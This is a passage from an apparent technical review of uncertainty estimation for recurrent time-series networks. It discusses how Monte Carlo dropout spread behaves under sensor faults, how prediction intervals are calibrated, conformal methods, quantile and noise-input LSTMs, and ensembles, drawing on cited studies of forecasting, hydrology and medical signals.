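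Two benchmarks from 2026 inject sensor faults. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tests ten types of failure on nine datasets, and *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests eight on four datasets. Each includes a recurrent model, an xLSTM in the first and a GRU in the second. Both benchmarks measure how much the forecast error grows, but not how the predictive spread changes. For most faults, claims about how the dropout spread behaves are therefore predictions from theory.

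A stuck sensor repeats a plausible value, so the spread of the network's predictions should stay near its usual level. If the network is forecasting the same sensor, it will soon predict the frozen value, and the residual can become smaller than normal because the reading no longer contains noise. A detector then has to use the fact that the other sensors are still changing. A stuck sensor can also greatly reduce accuracy. Brandt and colleagues fixed one sensor at a constant between its average and three standard deviations above it. This was the most damaging failure overall, raising the error across models to 1.9 times normal, compared with 1.07 times for the mildest failure.

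Windmann and colleagues froze sensors at their last valid reading. In the two datasets where the models forecast every sensor, stuck and missing readings hurt the forecasts most. When the researchers changed one of these tasks to forecast only oil temperature over the same 96 hours, errors in the values, such as noise, hurt all seven models most. This makes sense because a frozen sensor removes the recent history of the quantity it measures, which matters most when that quantity is the target.

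A dead sensor can widen or narrow the spread of the dropout predictions, as in the two-sensor example. The spread tends to narrow if the software replaces the dead reading with the sensor's average.

The forecast itself may stay accurate if the model was trained with dropout on its inputs. Brandt and colleagues trained a transformer with whole sensors randomly removed, which resembles the fixed input masks of recurrent variational dropout. When they replaced one sensor's readings with that sensor's mean, the error rose by an average of only 3.4 percent. Without such a replacement, it rose by 48 percent across all ten types of failure. The training therefore helps most if something else has already detected the failure and the sensor's readings can be replaced.

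Slow sensor drift is hard to detect with a residual alarm based on one-step-ahead forecasts. A sensor that drifts by 0.01 standard deviations an hour is off by 2.4 standard deviations after ten days, but a forecast that follows the latest reading is wrong by only about 0.01 each hour. Other sensors can reveal the drift if the network has learned how they are related. The dropout spread will grow if the drift moves the reading away from its average, and shrink if it moves a high reading back towards the average.

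Extra noise in a sensor should raise both its residual and the dropout standard deviation, but the residual more. Suppose a standardised sensor usually has a forecast error of 0.3 and then gains noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its residual grows to at least 1.04, about 3.5 times its usual size. In the linear formula, the sensor's contribution to the dropout standard deviation grows by a factor of only 1.4, because its mean square rises from 1 to 2.

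Jalayer and colleagues added four kinds of noise to the bearing records and again flagged records with high entropy:

| Noise power relative to the signal | Dropout network (%) | Mixed ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About three times as strong | 73–75 | 87–100 |
| Equal | 39–52 | 74–87 |
| About a third as strong | 19–38 | 48–59 |

The dropout network flagged 10 percent of clean records, so it barely detected the weakest noise of some kinds. Even that noise had a standard deviation more than half that of the signal. Dropout acted only on the LSTM's output, so the experiment does not show how a network with masks on its recurrent connections would respond.

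Some systems remove noise before the network receives the data. *An Anomaly Detection Method for Satellites Using Monte Carlo Dropout* (2022) smooths the telemetry using a threshold two standard deviations above the moving average. This could keep an isolated spike from disturbing the forecast or widening the band, but it would not help with a frozen reading.

The effect of missing readings depends on how the software fills the gaps. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) removed half the values from the inputs of models for fusion experiments. An LSTM's error rose by 57 percent when zeros filled the gaps and by about 0 percent when the last valid reading filled them. Repeating the last reading is clearly better for accuracy when the gaps are short and scattered.

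Repeating the last reading during a gap also hides the gap from the network. After six hours without data, the network receives the same input as it would from a steady process or a stuck sensor, so the dropout spread can't reflect the missing information. Long gaps are common enough that *Physically-Constrained Mamba-SDE for Remaining Useful Life Prediction under Irregular Observations* (2026) simulates network outages separately from randomly lost readings. A monitoring system should record how old each reading is and raise a separate alarm for gaps, since it can detect them without a statistical estimate.

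### Telling a broken sensor from a changed process

A faulty pressure gauge and a failing cooler require different responses, and the two alarms together may help an operator tell them apart. Yong, Fathy and Brintrup (2021), in *Bayesian Autoencoders for Drift Detection in Industrial Environments*, studied a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors. They trained ten autoencoders, networks that reconstruct their own inputs, on data from a healthy machine. The reconstruction error corresponds to the residual, and the variation among the ten reconstructions corresponds to the spread. The networks used neither dropout nor recurrence, so the evidence is indirect.

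When Yong and colleagues added noise or a constant offset to one sensor, the reconstruction error rose sharply and the spread rose much less. The networks still reconstructed the normal shape of the signal, so the faulty reading differed clearly from the reconstruction. In their example of a pressure sensor when the cooler was close to failure, the error changed little but the spread increased significantly. The predicted noise also rose steeply as the cooler failed, but not when one sensor became noisier. Yong and colleagues attribute that rise to a failing cooler affecting several sensors at once.

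In the linear dropout formula, the spread also depends on how many sensors are affected. If 17 equally weighted sensors are typically one standard deviation from their averages, moving one to three standard deviations raises the spread by 21 percent, while moving all of them that far triples it.

Fang, Shen and Kifer (2019), in *Evaluating Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties of Time Series Deep Learning Models*, found that an LSTM's dropout spread did respond to a broad change of this kind. They trained the network to predict soil moisture in one of 18 regions of the United States and then ran it on the others. The spread was smallest in the training region, somewhat larger next to it and much larger farther away, where both climate and soil differed. In their main experiment, they had raised the dropout rate to 0.6 to make the uncertainty match the errors, whereas Sun and colleagues used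 0.1.

These results suggest using a residual alarm for single faulty sensors and a spread alarm for changes that affect many inputs. Yong and colleagues propose grouping readings automatically by their reconstruction error, spread and predicted noise, but leave a detailed analysis to future work. In their plots, readings from the failing cooler clustered separately from readings with a faulty pressure sensor.

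## Calibration on ordinary data and under gradual change

A residual alarm can work with bands of any overall width, because its threshold comes from normal data. Bands published as 95 percent prediction intervals have no such threshold, so their width has to be right. Raw dropout bands are often too narrow. They leave out measurement noise unless someone adds it, and their width depends on a dropout rate that people tend to choose for other reasons.

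### From spread to coverage

Suppose that forecast errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the forecaster builds a 95 percent band from a standard deviation of $s$. The band extends $1.96s$ on either side of the forecast, and the share of outcomes inside it is

$$\text{coverage} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $a$. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the dropout passes have a spread of 1, the band covers about 67 percent of outcomes. One outcome in three then falls outside, when the forecaster has promised one in twenty.

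| Standard deviation used for the band | Full width of the band | Actual coverage when errors have a standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 38% |
| 1 | 3.9 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 86% |
| 2 | 7.8 | 95% |
| 4 | 15.7 | 99.99% |

Leaving noise out of the band can explain the whole shortfall in coverage. Suppose the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2, and so a variance of 4, with 1 from uncertainty about the weights and 3 from noise. A dropout spread of 1 then measures the weight uncertainty exactly, but the raw 95 percent band covers only 67 percent of outcomes. More training data can lower coverage further. If it cuts the weight variance to 0.25, the error standard deviation falls slightly, to 1.8, but the dropout spread halves and coverage drops to 41 percent. Adding the noise variance to the dropout variance would restore 95 percent coverage in both cases.

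A band can also be too wide, which is easier to overlook because the coverage looks excellent. Suppose a river is forecast to reach 3 metres, with an error standard deviation of 0.25 metres. The upper end of a correct 95 percent band is about 3.5 metres, and that of a band twice as wide is about 4 metres. If the embankment is 3.8 metres high, the wider band makes the flood risk look worth acting on, although the true chance of overtopping is less than one in a thousand.

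A band can be too wide because it counts the effect of the masks twice. Fang and colleagues, in their 2019 work on soil moisture, and Atila and Spence both add the dropout variance to a noise variance that the network learns as a second output. During training, each forecast comes from a randomly masked network, so the squared errors that this output learns to match already include the variation between masks. In the example above, the output would learn a variance of 4 instead of 3, and adding the dropout variance would bring the total to 5. The band would then cover about 97 percent of outcomes. Overfitting narrows the band by shrinking the learned noise variance. The forecaster therefore needs held-out data to check whether the combined band is too wide or too narrow.

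### The dropout rate as a width control

Fang and colleagues trained an LSTM on one year of satellite measurements covering the continental United States. They then searched for a single dropout rate that would make the combined uncertainty in the second year match the size of the errors, and chose 0.6.

That is far above the limit of 0.2 that van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2017) recommend in *Bayesian LSTMs in medicine*. Their LSTMs converged poorly and overfitted strongly at rates around 0.5. They acknowledge that low rates weaken the uncertainty estimate but consider the remaining variation sufficient, though they did not test how large it is. For a linear unit with fixed weights, the spread at 0.6 is about 2.4 times the spread at 0.2, so the two recommendations can lead to very different intervals.

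Tuning for accuracy can also produce widely different dropout rates within one task. In *Prediction Uncertainty Estimation for Hate Speech Classification*, Miok, Nguyen-Doan and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs on several numerical representations of social media posts. After tuning, the dropout rate on the recurrent connections was 0.2 with one word representation, 0.5 with another and 0.75 with a sentence representation. In the linear formula, the highest rate gives about 3.5 times the spread of the lowest. Training would offset some of this difference, but the rates were not tuned to give the right amount of spread.

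A single dropout rate may not suit every output either. Nayak, Eskandarian and Doerzaph (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation of pedestrian future trajectory using Bayesian approximation*, predicted where people would walk. In one example, from a network that combines convolutional layers with an LSTM, raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.4 widened the uncertainty band considerably along the main direction of walking but made no clear difference sideways. If the sideways band is too narrow in such a model, a higher rate may only make the forward band too wide.

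### Intervals checked against outcomes

Fang and colleagues tested their tuned network on a third year. They plotted a calibration curve, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, and found it close to the ideal straight line. The predicted uncertainty also matched the geographic pattern of the errors reasonably well. Both were larger in the east of the country than in the west, and the errors were largest in the forests of the Northeast and Northwest, where dense vegetation disturbs the satellite signal and frozen ground reduces the amount of training data.

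This is good evidence for the whole procedure, which includes a learned noise term and a dropout rate fitted to real errors, but it is little evidence about a raw dropout band at a rate chosen for accuracy. The error measure in the maps also subtracts each location's average error, so a forecast that was always too wet by the same amount would have zero measured error. If a forecast is off by one standard deviation of the remaining error, a 95 percent band with the right spread covers only 83 percent of outcomes.

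Nayak and colleagues tested raw dropout bands, with no noise term added. Their LSTM received 3.2 seconds of a pedestrian's movement and predicted the next few seconds, using 30 dropout passes. If the bands were calibrated, the true position would lie within two standard deviations of the average forecast about 95 percent of the time. For forecasts up to 3.2 seconds ahead, it did so about 90 percent of the time along the main direction of walking and less often along the other axis.

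If the errors were normal, 90 percent coverage would mean that the spread was only about 18 percent too small. That is surprisingly good for a band without noise, so a raw band doesn't have to fail badly. But the test may have been easy. Nayak and colleagues had only about 420 walks from the scene, so they cut them into 1,597 overlapping sequences for training and testing. If pieces of the same walk ended up in both sets, the network had already trained on much of what it had to predict.

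The coverage figures also apply to each direction and each moment separately, whereas a self-driving car has to avoid the pedestrian's whole path. If the forward and sideways errors were independent and each band covered 90 percent, both bands would contain the true position only 81 percent of the time. Over 12 future steps with independent errors, bands that each cover 95 percent would contain the whole path only 54 percent of the time. Real errors persist from one step to the next, so the true figure would lie between 54 and 95 percent.

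Forecast errors grew in all of Nayak and colleagues' models as the forecasts went further ahead, but the LSTM's band stayed about the same width in the example path they plotted. Beyond 4.8 seconds, the combined convolutional and LSTM network had the best coverage, at about 80 percent in the main direction. If the errors were normally distributed, this coverage would mean that the network's predicted spread was about 36 percent too small.

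The raw dropout band did much worse in a newer comparison. *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series* (Zaytsev, Kuskova and Coppedge, 2026) forecasts yearly indicators of democracy for 139 countries over 35 years, and compares its own model with two linear models and a one-layer LSTM that used MC dropout. Its model's nominal 90 percent intervals had close to 90 percent coverage at every forecast distance, while the LSTM's intervals covered substantially less.

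For the linear models, Zaytsev and colleagues built intervals by adding a randomly chosen error from the training data to a forecast, so these intervals include noise. For the LSTM, they used only the outputs of the dropout passes. The result confirms that a raw dropout band can make a poor prediction interval, but the LSTM might have done much better if its intervals had also included noise. The undercoverage appeared again in a second dataset with 89 countries and 75 years. The additional data did not fix it, which is what one would expect if the missing noise was the main cause.

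The LSTM also had consistently worse scores than their own model on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast distribution and an outcome $y$, this is

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. The first term penalises draws that are far from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread, so that a forecaster gains nothing by pretending to be certain.

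CRPS is not very sensitive to the width of a forecast's intervals. With normal errors that have a standard deviation of 2, a correct forecast distribution scores 1.13 on average. Halving its standard deviation raises the score to 1.22, which is only 8 percent worse, although the 95 percent interval then covers only 67 percent of outcomes. Doubling the standard deviation raises the score to 1.31, and a forecast with no spread scores only 41 percent worse than the correct one. A large difference in CRPS between two models is therefore more likely to reflect the accuracy of their forecasts than the width of their intervals, and a model can be badly calibrated even when its CRPS is only slightly worse.

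The two structural-response studies from 2026 plot 95 percent bands but don't report how often the true response fell inside them, so they give only limited evidence of calibration. Atila and Spence write that the true displacement of a simulated building lay inside the band "for most of the time" in the examples they plotted, which they chose for having errors close to the median. Sapkota and colleagues also plot bands around typical forecasts. They had the true response for all 440 test simulations in their three case studies, so they could easily have calculated the coverage rate.

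Sapkota and colleagues' uncertainty band can be too narrow even without measurement noise, because it leaves out the mismatch between model and simulation. Atila and Spence's predicted variance is meant to cover that mismatch. Sharma's 2025 engine model, which also includes a learned noise term, has the best coverage figures among recent recurrent models.

### Rare extremes

Intervals can have correct average coverage and still fail at the moments that matter most. Each of Atila and Spence's earthquake simulations lasts 60 seconds, so a band with exactly 95 percent coverage could miss the three seconds in which the building sways furthest. An engineer who wants to know whether the frame will survive needs to know how often the band contains the peak displacement, counting one peak per simulation.

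Atila and Spence did examine peaks in another way. For each of 200 test simulations per building, they compared the largest error over time with the largest predicted variance, averaged over the parts of the structure. The two had a moderate positive correlation for all three models and both buildings. They suggest using the variance to choose which cases to simulate in full, which seems reasonable. However, violent shaking probably increases both the errors and the variance, so a simpler rule, such as picking the cases with the largest predicted displacement, might work equally well. They did not compare the two rules.

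Commercial forecasts have the same problem. *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* describes how Uber forecast trip numbers during special events, partly to set driver incentives. If a city has 15 such days a year, they hardly affect average coverage, so the forecaster would have to score them separately to detect poor coverage on those days.

Separate scoring requires a lot of data. If the true coverage on event days were 85 percent instead of 95, the chance of seeing at most one miss in 15 event days would still be about one in three. A year of results could therefore easily fail to show that a band misses three times as often as intended. The democracy forecasts have thousands of data points, but most countries change slowly, so years of upheaval, such as the collapse of Albania's institutions in 1991–1993, contribute little to the average. Errors also tend to be correlated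 between neighbouring time steps and neighbouring places, so a large test set may contain far fewer independent cases than its size suggests.

### Later periods

A test on later data is more demanding than a test on randomly selected data from the same period. Fang and colleagues trained on one year of data, tuned the dropout rate on the next and tested on the third. Their calibration curve shows that the rate still worked a year later, but one test year isn't enough to establish how long it would keep working.

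Gradual change may at first have little effect on coverage. Suppose a forecast develops a constant bias of $b$ error standard deviations while its 95 percent band stays the same. Coverage becomes

$$\Phi(1.96 - b) - \Phi(-1.96 - b)$$

which is 92 percent for $b = 0.5$, 83 percent for $b = 1$ and 48 percent for $b = 2$. The early stage is hard to detect. A drop from 95 to 92 percent becomes clearly distinguishable from chance, at about two standard errors, only after roughly 230 independent forecasts. With one forecast a day, that takes more than seven months, and longer if errors persist from day to day.

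The dropout spread may give no warning during this time, because for fixed weights and masks the outputs depend only on the inputs. For example, a network might predict soil moisture from the weather alone in a region where farmers begin to irrigate. The same rainfall and temperature now go with wetter soil, but the network still produces the same distribution of outputs, so the forecast is wrong and the spread does not widen. If the climate changes as well, the inputs change and the spread may grow, as it did when Fang and colleagues applied a network trained in one region to distant ones.

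Nayak and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between training and test data as a source of uncertainty separate from noise and uncertainty about the model. Their dropout bands estimate only uncertainty about the model. A forecaster therefore has to keep comparing intervals with actual outcomes, and recent results are more informative than an average since launch.

### Whether the spread finds mistakes

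A classifier has no interval to check, but its user may still want to know which answers are likely to be wrong. An ordinary network already gives one indication, the probability that its final softmax step assigns to the chosen class. The dropout spread is worth the extra computation only if it adds information about likely errors beyond this probability.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a large overlap. As in the collapse onto one class, the same shift in the raw scores moves a probability less when it is close to 0 or 1. With two classes, if the masks vary the difference between the raw scores with a standard deviation of $s_a$, the spread of a probability $\pi$ is approximately

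$$\pi(1-\pi)\,s_a$$

With $s_a = 0.5$, the spread is 0.125 at a probability of 0.5, 0.045 at 0.9 and 0.005 at 0.99. If $s_a$ were the same for every input, ranking by spread and ranking by confidence would give the same order. The spread can improve the ranking only if the raw scores vary more on some inputs than on others, and if the network is wrong more often on those inputs than its average probability implies.

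On familiar data, many mistakes come from ambiguous cases. The average probability identifies them, but the spread alone would rank them among the safest if the passes agree, as they did for the pump, which received a probability of 0.5 in every pass.

In an early test on medical signals, Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby used MC dropout with 100 passes on heartbeats, heart sounds, newborns' vital signs and records of brain injuries. Most of their networks drew a new mask at every time step and applied dropout only to the input and output connections, so the passes did not sample the recurrent weights. Averaging the passes raised accuracy slightly, from 98.15 to 98.34 percent for heartbeats and from 94.49 to 95.21 percent for brain injuries.

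Their heart-sound test comes closest to comparing spread with confidence. A competition allowed networks to label a recording as noisy and penalized this less than a wrong diagnosis. The ordinary LSTM used the label when its average probability was between 0.45 and 0.55, and the MC dropout version used it when the average standard deviation of the passes exceeded 0.13.

| | Ordinary LSTM, confidence rule | MC dropout, spread rule |
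|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (abnormal hearts found) | 0.675 | 0.707 |
| Specificity (normal hearts recognised) | 0.880 | 0.889 |
| Competition score | 0.778 | 0.798 |

The spread rule did better, but this doesn't establish that spread is the better sign of error. The MC dropout version also averaged 100 passes, which can improve the diagnoses themselves. The two rules could also reject very different recordings. Probabilities with average $\bar\pi$ have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}$, so the spread rule, with its threshold of 0.13, can reject a recording with an average probability anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.98. The confidence rule could reject only recordings with a probability in a narrow range around 0.5. A fair comparison would apply both rules to the same averaged predictions and let each reject the same number of recordings.

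For the other signals, van der Westhuizen and Lasenby show examples of confident and uncertain classifications, which they call cherry-picked. The uncertain signals look abnormal or noisy. They could have used the heartbeat data to measure precisely how often a wrong answer had a larger spread than a right one, since the network made roughly 700 mistakes on about 42,700 test beats (98.34 percent accuracy).

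Even a good result would have applied mainly to patients whose data the network was trained on. The newborn data contained 134,812 short segments from only three babies, in three classes: normal, dying and brain haemorrhage. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby split the segments at random between training and testing. If each baby supplied one class, the network could have reached its 99.8 percent accuracy by recognising the baby instead of the condition. Its confidence and spread would then not indicate how it would perform on a fourth baby.

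In Miok and colleagues' experiments with social media posts, MC dropout did not reliably improve accuracy. On their largest dataset, 3,000 tweets, it lowered accuracy from 75.0 to 72.0 percent with one representation of the words and raised it from 74.7 to 75.2 percent with another. To examine individual mistakes, they used the sampled probabilities for each post to plot it as a point on a map, where colour showed the average probability and shape showed whether the answer was right. The map can help a moderator inspect doubtful posts, but it doesn't measure whether the spread of the sampled probabilities helps identify errors that the average misses.

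In the supernova tests, which compared the two measures more directly, filtering predictions by spread removed errors no better than filtering by average probability. Average probability is therefore the natural baseline on familiar data. A user can check whether the spread adds anything by grouping predictions with similar average probabilities and comparing the error rates of high-spread and low-spread predictions within each group.

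## Corrections and alternatives

A dropout band can have the wrong width, leave out the noise in the observations, or stay narrow on an unfamiliar sequence because every pass produces the same error. These faults need different remedies. For example, widening every band by the same factor can't make the spread any better at identifying unfamiliar inputs.

### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, train the dropout rate together with the weights, so that the user no longer has to search for it. Their objective keeps both parts of the KL term that depend on $p$. For one layer with $K$ units under the mask, these are

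$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\ell^2(1-p)}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2 - K\,H(p)\right), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so it pulls the rate towards one half. Ordinary dropout training can omit it because the rate is fixed, which makes the entropy constant. As the number of training cases $N$ grows, both parts have less influence relative to the prediction loss, which usually pushes the rate down.

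Training also needs the gradient of the loss with respect to $p$, and a mask that jumps between 0 and 1 doesn't provide a usable one. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth version:

$$\tilde m = 1 - \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $t$ is a small constant called the temperature. With $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.1$, $u = 0.9$ gives a mask value of 0.0003 and $u = 0.5$ gives 0.999999. Most mask values are close to the 0 or 1 of an ordinary mask, but they change smoothly with $p$.

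The method adds one number per layer and matched hand-tuned dropout on standard regression datasets. In those tests, the rate on the input layer always fell to essentially zero. If the same happened in a recurrent forecaster, no pass would drop a sensor, and the spread would no longer reflect how much the forecast depends on each sensor. Atila and Spence's LSTM shows that learned rates are practical in recurrent networks, but the masks are still independent, so a learned rate can't produce the correlations between weights that would reveal when two sensors contradict each other.

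### Rescaling on held-out data

A simpler correction leaves the network unchanged and multiplies every standard deviation by one factor. For normal errors, the factor that maximises the likelihood on $n$ held-out cases is

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\bar y_i)^2}{s_i^2}}$$

If the spread is always 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, then $a = 2$ and the coverage of a 95 percent band rises from 67 to 95 percent.

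Multiplying the dropout spread by a single factor works badly when the band is too narrow because it leaves out noise. Suppose the noise has a variance of 3 and the dropout spread correctly measures the remaining variance, which is 0.25 on calm days and 4 on stormy ones. If half the days are stormy, the fitted factor is 2.7. The rescaled 95 percent band then covers 86 percent of outcomes on calm days and more than 99.9 percent on stormy ones. Adding the noise variance of 3 to the dropout variance instead would give 95 percent coverage on both. The forecaster should therefore fit a noise term first and rescale afterwards.

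### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses held-out errors, but doesn't assume that they follow a normal distribution. With MC dropout, a common recipe for a 95 percent interval is:

1. Set aside $n$ cases that played no part in training or tuning.
2. Compute a score for each, $r_i = |y_i - \bar y_i| / s_i$, where $s_i$ is the dropout spread.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil 0.95\,(n+1)\rceil$, counted from the smallest. Call it $\hat q$.
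4. For a new case, report the interval $\bar y \pm \hat q\, s$.

With 99 held-out cases, $\hat q$ is the 95th smallest score. With fewer than 19, the recipe can't give a finite interval.

The interval contains the true value with probability at least 95 percent if the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so it exceeds $\hat q$ at most 5 percent of the time. This average coverage holds even if the dropout spread is useless, but a poor spread makes the intervals wider than necessary, or too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

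Time series usually break the assumption because neighbouring errors are similar. With 480 independent scores, the coverage from a single held-out set typically differs from 95 percent by about 1 percentage point. If the 480 scores are hourly and the error stays the same all day, there are only 20 independent values, and the typical difference is about 4.5 points. Changes in the size of the errors over time affect coverage more. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 in the held-out period and 3 afterwards, a conformal band of constant width would cover 81 percent of outcomes.

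Online conformal methods, such as the one in *Attention-Based Feature Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025), address this by updating the interval as outcomes arrive. A basic version raises $\hat q$ by $0.95\gamma$ after each miss and lowers it by $0.05\gamma$ after each hit, where $\gamma$ is a chosen step size. These changes balance when one outcome in twenty falls outside the interval. If the scores are bounded, this controls the long-run miss rate without assuming exchangeability, but the interval widens only after it has begun to miss. A plant's intervals could be too wide all summer and too narrow in every storm and still meet the target.

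Exchangeability is more plausible when the data consist of many separate sequences, such as simulated earthquakes. The user can then score each sequence by its largest scaled error over time, and the resulting band contains the whole path with the stated probability. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) also optimises the shape of the region. It compares this approach with MC dropout, a conformal method for recurrent networks and three newer conformal methods on simulated and real time series. The optimised regions were the most efficient of any valid method in every case study.

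### Outputs that include the noise

If the uncertainty estimate leaves out observation noise, the network can include it by predicting a distribution. A normal distribution with a learned variance is the simplest choice, but river flow is skewed and can't be negative. In *Quantification of Data and Model Uncertainty for Deep Learning-based Streamflow Prediction*, Peng, Wright and colleagues (2026) use a mixture of asymmetric Laplace distributions, which earlier hydrological work had found reliable. They also learn distributions over the LSTM's weights and represent errors in the satellite rainfall and in the measured streamflow separately.

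Separating rainfall errors from errors in the weights could show an operator whether better rain gauges would help. The separation is hard to verify, though, because Peng and colleagues infer the rainfall errors from the streamflow model itself. If the model predicts too little flow, the rainfall may have been underestimated or the weights may be wrong, and the flow record alone isn't always enough to tell which.

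Quantile outputs avoid choosing a distribution. To predict the quantile at level $\tau$, the network minimises

$$L_\tau(y,\hat y) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y\\ (1-\tau)\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y < \hat y\end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, the loss penalizes underprediction 19 times as heavily as overprediction of the same size, so the average loss is lowest when 95 percent of outcomes fall below the prediction. In *QDeepGR4J*, Kapoor and Chandra (2025) train separate networks for the 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles of Australian streamflow, and the outer two give a 90 percent interval. They report better interval scores than baseline deep learning models. Training three networks triples the computation, and the loss does not prevent the predicted 5 percent quantile from rising above the median.

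Quantile outputs, like a learned variance, leave out doubt about the weights.

### LSTMs with a noise input

Separate distributions for each day don't show how the flows on different days are related. A forecaster who needs the total flow over ten days has to know whether high flow on the first day makes high flow on the second more likely. Ruparell, Hunt and colleagues (2026) address this with two models in *AI-generated ensemble river flow forecasting*. One of them, the Seeded-LSTM, takes random noise as an extra input. Each draw of the noise produces a complete 10-day forecast, and the user can generate as many as needed. Kraft, Stalder and colleagues took a similar approach in *Modeling uncertainty with engression* and found that a generative LSTM gave better uncertainty estimates for runoff than quantile regression.

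The network has to learn how strongly to respond to the noise. Ruparell, Hascoet and colleagues (2026), in *Joint distribution of upstream runoff governs downstream river-discharge prediction uncertainty*, start from a trained LSTM, add the noise input with weights of zero, and then continue training on eight forecasts at a time with the fair CRPS:

$$\text{fair CRPS} = \bar e - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar d$$

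Here $\bar e$ is the average distance between a forecast and the outcome, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between two different forecasts. If $\bar d$ also included each forecast's zero distance to itself, a network making eight forecasts would be trained with only seven eighths of the correct reward for spread, and its forecasts would become too similar.

They tested this model on 793 Japanese river gauges, always in basins left out of training, and compared it with an LSTM that predicts a log-normal distribution. Each model either predicted a river's flow directly or predicted the runoff of many small catchments, which a routing model then combined. The table gives the median coverage of nominal 90 percent intervals.

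| How the downstream forecasts were made | Noise input | Log-normal output |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for the whole basin | 68% | 78% |
| From catchments with matched draws | 67% | 77% |
| From catchments with independent draws | 29% | 36% |

Independent draws fail because their errors cancel, as they do with redrawn masks in the tank example. If 235 equal catchments have independent errors, the standard deviation of the total error is about 15 times smaller than if the errors rise and fall together. On the Kitakami river, which has 235 upstream gauges, every forecast from independent draws lay above the observed flow. Forecasts from matched draws spanned the observed flow but were too spread out for much of the year, because errors in distant catchments aren't perfectly correlated.

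When one network serves all the catchments in a river system, they share any error in its weights, so each MC dropout pass should use one set of masks for the whole system. The derivation covers only this weight uncertainty and doesn't specify how to match the noise across catchments.

Even the direct forecasts in the table missed the truth more than twice as often as intended. A network with random inputs can learn only the scatter present in its training data. *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026) found a similar shortfall in a non-recurrent model. The spread of its forecasts was 0.35 to 0.73 times the size of their errors, when the two should have been equal. The version with the best CRPS had a ratio of 0.45 and the one with the worst had a ratio of 0.73, so choosing by CRPS alone would have favoured a more overconfident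 version.

### Ensembles and shared weights

An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Ensembles did best in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison, and in Ulmer's tests in three languages an ensemble was the only recurrent method to beat the ordinary LSTM every time. Ten networks need ten times as much computation to train and ten times as much storage as one. At prediction time, one pass through each of the ten takes less computation than 50 dropout passes through a single network.

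BatchEnsemble reduces the storage by having all members share one weight matrix, while each member learns its own vectors to scale the inputs and outputs of every layer. This resembles dropout with ten permanent masks, except that the mask values are learned. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a GRU and compares it with MC dropout and an ensemble of ten. The models forecast five steps ahead on two series, monthly electricity production in the United States and daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. They all also predict a noise variance, so the comparison is fairer to dropout than the democracy forecasts were.

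| | Single GRU | MC dropout | BatchEnsemble | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5,538 | 5,538 | 10,790 | 55,380 |
| Forecast error | Tied worst | Tied worst | Best | Close second |
| Likelihood, electricity | Better than dropout | Worst | Best | Better than dropout |
| Likelihood, temperature | Worse than dropout | Better than single | Best | Not best |
| Calibration, temperature | Similar to dropout | Similar to single | Close second | Best |

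MC dropout was still useful for ranking forecasts. On the temperature series, its error rose as Blørstad and colleagues included less certain forecasts, as it should, whereas the single GRU ranked them in reverse order. But both ensembles generally had lower errors than MC dropout, though the differences were small at some cut-offs. The evidence is modest because the electricity series has only 397 values and the dropout rate stayed at 0.1 without tuning.

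The same study tested feed-forward networks on California house prices, with districts that had extreme values of two features moved from training to test. The square root of the average predicted variance can be compared with the typical error:

| Model | Error, ordinary test | Predicted, ordinary test | Error, shifted test | Predicted, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
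| MC dropout | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On the shifted data, MC dropout's uncertainty estimates matched the size of its errors most closely, but those errors were three times as large as the ensembles'. The full ensemble overestimated its errors by a factor of 3.6. It still had the best likelihood, so a few extreme districts may dominate these averages. The full ensemble's main advantage was better predictions.

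### Why separately trained networks can agree wrongly

Members of an ensemble share training data, inputs and architecture, so they also share the mistakes these cause. In *Assessing robustness and uncertainty in rainfall–runoff modelling using LSTM ensembles*, Bardossy and Loritz (2026) trained the same LSTM 100 times on British and American catchments, changing only the random starting weights. Performance in many individual catchments varied strongly between runs, but they concluded that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates still appeared overconfident.

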